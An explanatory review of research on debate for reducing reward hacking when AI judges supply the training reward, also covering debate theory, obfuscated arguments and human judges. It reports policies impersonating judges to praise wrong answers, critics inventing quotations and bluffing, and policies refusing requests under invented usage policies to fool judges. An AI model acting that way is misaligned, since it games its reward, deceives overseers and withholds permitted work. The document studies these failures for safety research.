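Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained could solve slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

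One network played both proposer and critic. In each role, it reasoned privately and then wrote a statement that the judge could read. The program averaged eight independent verdicts from the judge, so if six accepted the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

For each problem, the program picked one turn of the debate at random, sampled several versions of it and completed the debate from each. Only the chosen turn contributed to the update. The program could therefore compare alternative critiques of the same solution instead of giving a whole debate one score, which eases credit assignment.

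A proposer trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. It wrote passages in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, praising its own solution. The impersonation rate reached about 90 percent when training was 30 percent complete and nearly 100 percent when it was 60 percent complete. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

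In one example, a boss places nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. It then added approving comments from both the critic and the judge, and the judge accepted the answer. (The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon or already be finished.)

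With a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The table gives the best accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
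| Known answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed 45 percent of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the known answers. The gain at peak accuracy was only about 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened to accuracy after the peak. When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to run.

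The size of the gain is less certain than the statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this figure was overconfident because the calculation treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They combined four debate runs with slightly different settings and compared them with three runs without a critic.

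The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning alone could have delayed the reward hacking. It would not easily explain why the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling, but the main comparison does not fully separate the effect of the critic from that of smaller updates.

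Two simpler remedies for reward hacking failed. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the proposer exploited the judge even faster. When the proposer had to set out its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

Reward hacking may also generalise more easily than mathematical skill. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick which fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable training questions could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many problems.

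### Keeping the critic from winning everything

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, reports that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's statements. The judge was biased towards long arguments. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem.

The solution was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, except that at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even then, the proposer's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players.

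This resembles discriminator overpowering in text GANs, since one player wins so often that the other gets little useful signal. But the debate critic wins because the judge makes mistakes, whereas a GAN's discriminator wins by classifying text correctly. A word limit removes one way to deceive the judge, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Short critiques could still be effective. In one debate, a proposer looking for the smallest value of an expression used a boundary value that the problem's conditions ruled out. The critic pointed out the error in under 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. In another, the critic claimed that a correct solution was self-contradictory, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

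Asking the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions was to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer, and another was to present the strongest case against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, whichever instructions it had. It had learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems.

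Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, but training with the reward still brought its peak accuracy close to that of an ordinary proposer. They call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

Because developers deploy only the proposer's first answer, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. By that standard, a critic with an advantage gives the proposer a demanding test. But the critics in their experiments often relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. If developers have to silence a critic to stop this, they may also lose its substantive objections.

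Another experiment suggests that the critic found it harder to lead the judge to the right verdict than to reach that verdict itself. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the known answers to train the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

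Irving and colleagues had anticipated that the order of play might favour one side. Their remedies included simultaneous statements, a second debate with the roles reversed, and bonus points for the disadvantaged player, as in Go. To help, a fixed bonus would have to change which side the judge declares the winner. If developers only added it to the proposer's reward, it would act like a baseline and leave the average policy gradient unchanged.

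### Does the critic have to learn?

A frozen critic would avoid much of this trouble, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two players have to train together. RLAC's generator likewise learned to avoid a frozen critic's tests without fixing its bugs.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found little benefit from improving the critic. Its experiment imitated training without changing any model's weights, by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best before the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge found most convincing lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but the strongest of ten critiques was hardly better than an ordinary one.

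The results may disagree because one experiment optimized the proposer harder than the other. Selection can only pick from solutions the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can build up a trick over thousands of updates and apply it to every problem, as Kenton and colleagues' proposer did with impersonation. A fixed critic may be enough until the proposer learns to get around it. Arcadia Alignment raises this possibility and considers its own result inconclusive, because the experiment covered only a few dozen questions and could not detect small gains from a better critic.

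### Cycling and rebuttals

Two players can hold a steady win rate while both improve at the same pace or cycle through old strategies. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues ran a cross-play test, pitting saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The proposer improved against a fixed critic until about 40 percent of the way through training, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer until about 25 percent. After that the win rates were fairly stable, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

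The test would detect fast cycles better than slow ones because it matched each player only with opponents from within 5 percent of the training run, earlier or later. A critic could have forgotten how to expose a trick that the proposer had abandoned much earlier, as Irving and colleagues feared, without losing to any recent proposer. OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red gave better evidence on this point because they compared versions from throughout training.

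Kenton and colleagues also let the proposer reply to the critic. With the standard judge, this did not help. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the proposer could also reply. With the weakened judge and a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and one critique.

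This result makes slower learning a less likely explanation for debate's benefits, because the games with and without a rebuttal both have two players. It doesn't show that the arguments became more honest. When arguing before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's rebuttal used capital letters and made accusations of its own. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because it now had two accounts of the same step to compare.

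### Why do the two experiments disagree?

Wells and colleagues found that the judge became less reliable as debate training went on, while Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept the judge reliable for longer. The two set-ups were similar, but several differences between them could have affected the results.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
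| Main judge | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Easier, largely solved at the start | Harder, with room to improve |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | Longer |
| Critic's statement | Up to 768 tokens | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer where there is a rebuttal |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise how difficult the problems were. Qwen3-30B could already solve most problems in the easier set and judge solutions to them, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the players by cutting their reasoning short. A critic with little time to look for real mistakes may find it easier to win by bluffing. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, both players still had a lot of mathematics to learn.

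The critic's freedom to write at length seems a more direct explanation. A 768-token statement is several times as long as the highest limit Kenton and colleagues set for critiques, and their critic dominated when they set no limit. The two studies' findings on unrestricted critics are therefore consistent.

Wells and colleagues saw slower deterioration with their stronger judge, probably because of the judge's strength. The critic's advantage over the judge may matter more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate helps when the critic can classify answers more accurately than the judge can alone.

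Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time. A useful first test would repeat the experiment with the Llama judge and limit the critic to 100 words. If the judge still ended up rejecting correct solutions, the length of the critiques could not be the main cause. Both studies also used mathematics, where a judge can often check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but empty arguments to be harder to recognise on questions of taste or value, where developers most need a judge.

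## Do the theoretical guarantees for debate survive limited debaters and weak judges?

Debate's theoretical guarantees weaken when the debaters have limited computing power, and they offer little protection against a judge with consistent biases. The original theorem holds only for perfect players. A newer version of the game allows for limited players, but it works well only for arguments that still hold when they contain some errors, and models learned almost nothing in the first attempt to train them on it.

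GAN theory described an equilibrium that text GANs did not reach. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system will play debate perfectly either. They hoped that players close to the optimum would still try to be honest, but admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

### What perfect debaters could achieve

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six, but Alice claims seven. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

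| Range | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check the additions and whether 15 is prime. The tree of possible debates has 16 endpoints, and the judge looks at one of them. For numbers up to about a million, the debate would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had said six and kept giving true counts, Bob could not have won.

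Irving and colleagues, who use a larger version of this example, generalise it with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Let the judge be a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With perfect play, Alice can win a debate about question $q$ exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1$$

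In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. By a standard theorem, every problem in the class PSPACE has this form, with a polynomial number of statements. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer can decide the problems in NP, a class that most researchers believe is much smaller.

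The judge needs to read only part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge must consult grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

The debaters have the harder job. To find Alice's mistake, Bob had to know the true count for every range. If he had picked a half at random each round, his chance of reaching the false claim about 15 would have been one in 16. With 20 rounds, it would be about one in a million.

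### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could exploit this limit. They ran debates about physics problems with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help.

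Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. A debater builds such an argument by repeatedly picking subclaims that support the answer and would each have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After many steps, some of the subclaims are almost certainly false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

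Honest arguments can be long, so a judge who rejected every long argument could reject honest ones too. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, about 30 steps covered less than half of the reasoning. If 60 steps each have an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 55 percent.

They concluded that with limited debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough to stay correct despite a few flaws. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) deals with the first case, proving that the debater arguing for the correct answer can get the larger expected reward even with limited computing time. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that the debaters have to write out the whole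 argument instead of examining one small part of it.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the second case with a new game, in which Bob no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high.
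4. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those. If the new estimates contradict his old one in the direction Alice named, she gains the size of the difference. If they contradict it in the other direction, she loses the same amount.
5. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice claims that a number has no factor in any of ten ranges. Exactly one range contains a factor, but nobody knows which. Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero, so Bob has countered the obfuscated argument without finding the false claim.

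Bob can also use the same estimates against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten claims are true, but he says that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about her conclusion, because he gives it a probability of 0, but his estimate for each claim is off by only 0.1. Alice can gain very little from such small errors.

The theorem therefore assumes that honest arguments are stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim can overturn the conclusion with a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$, so a lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. The ten-part argument has $\rho=10$, because errors of 0.1 can overturn it with certainty. If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to erase the majority. Bob can deny the conclusion only by giving each of the 60 a 25 percent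 chance of being wrong, so this argument has $\rho=4$.

Each round of the game counts $\rho$ times as much as the one before, so that catching Bob late outweighs any earlier losses. Alice also gets a small opening reward in proportion to how likely Bob considers her answer. In a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim then earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however capable Bob is. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward down to

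$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $c$ is the share of questions she answers correctly and $\eta$ is a small error. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but not exponentially more as the questions get longer. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, she may lose, but instability doesn't help her win with a false one.

The original proof defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

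### What the proof leaves to training

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth. For hard questions, this would take exponential computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run the procedure. The bound on Bob's size also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can use only a few in each round.

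The guarantee also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other finds the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof has a similar requirement for the discriminator.

Even if Bob debates well, Alice gets only a weak training signal. With three levels of subclaims, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256 of a point if $\rho=4$ and 1/10,000 if $\rho=10$. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$. Choosing a subclaim at random in every round would take about $q^d$ debates, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. A good Bob improves on this only if the argument is stable. If every subclaim has to be true, $\rho$ equals $q$ and there is no improvement.

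Barnes made a related objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the original version. She admired the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had originally asked how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol does not cover honest arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be right. Irving agreed. The paper suggests having a computer check formal proofs in mathematics and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

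Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar knowledge and abilities. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. Two copies of the same model start with the same knowledge and abilities, but training them separately could make them diverge.

### The first attempt to train it

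Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Stronger models stood in for the human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided whether each final subclaim was true. They updated the estimator five times for each prover update, in line with the theory. The estimator also learned directly from true-or-false labels for the subclaims, which developers would not have for questions that nobody can answer.

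It still learned very little. Its error fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the KL divergence from its starting point remained almost flat, so the prover had barely changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly all of them close to 50 percent.

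Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that models can learn to follow them. That is fair, but their experiment can't establish their further claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show where the game would lead. They list small models, shallow debates and poor subclaims among their limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The result most resembles a text GAN without pretraining, where neither player produces anything good enough for the other to learn from. Their proposed remedy also resembles pretraining, since it trains the estimator alone on coherent subclaims before the game begins.

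### When does a critic help a weak judge?

The simpler game with a proposer and a critic has no comparable theorem, but experiments show how much its value depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. In one condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer unopposed. In the other, a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its own view. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

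| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

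The two small changes could be due to chance. On the code problems, the pair with the largest difference in solving ability gained nothing, so a stronger debater is not enough. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge checked much less after the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition matters on its own.

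Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters for training because a policy learns to repeat wrong answers that the judge accepts. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Arcadia Alignment found little benefit from stronger critiques on programming problems, and no detectable benefit on logic puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. If debate's value came from near-perfect play, stronger critiques should have helped more. Other effects varied with the task. On the logic puzzles, choosing solutions the judge favoured raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge is not always harmful. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs. The judge in this experiment had to give a one-word verdict without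 reasoning first, which may have limited how much it could benefit from a better critique.

### Do people make better judges?

People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy argued for one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words.

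| Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, weighted, after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gains for people are encouraging, but a single human judge remained a poor source of reward, since random guessing would be right half the time. The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because these two models started at about 85 percent and had less room to improve, while Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the human judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, could easily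 have been due to chance.

Groups of model judges did no better than single ones. When copies of the same model deliberated, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority's verdict more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In panels of different models, it switched more often when it was wrong. A developer who wants several model judges is therefore probably better off using different models.

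### How deeply can a policy fool its judge?

Kenton and colleagues expected judge hacking to get worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If so, a developer could prevent it by using a judge at least as capable as the policy. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small Qwen policies on school mathematics problems against frozen judges, nearly all of them at least as large as the policy. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and there was no critic. The table shows the results for the half-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33 percent of new problems before training.

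| Judge's parameters | Judge's skill (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Even the judge with about 15 times as many parameters as the policy ended up accepting nearly half of the policy's wrong answers. One accepted solution, from the larger policy, was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

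Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers. Wang cites earlier work that described the same pattern as "more convincing, not more correct". When Wang rewarded the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) for correct answers instead of the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear gain with either reward.

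Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply, and this ability seemed to matter more than the gap between judge and policy. For example, a judge with 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge with 4.9 times as many. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Judge size also didn't reliably predict resistance, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers differed widely in how much they resisted.

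A judge that worked out its own answer before reading the proposed one would probably have caught the faulty addition. That defence is least useful on questions the judge can't answer alone, which are the ones debate is meant for.

Giving the judge time to reason doesn't remove the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges on its ratings. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others did not. Both kinds agreed with the large model about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but policies trained against the non-reasoning judges showed ordinary reward hacking, while those trained against the reasoning judges got very high ratings from the large model as well as from the judges they were trained against.

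The models had learned to fool both judges by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues also used a larger model in place of human judgment, and this result shows that such a model can share the training judge's weaknesses. A critic could have pointed out that the usage policy didn't exist, but this would have helped only a judge that checked the claim.
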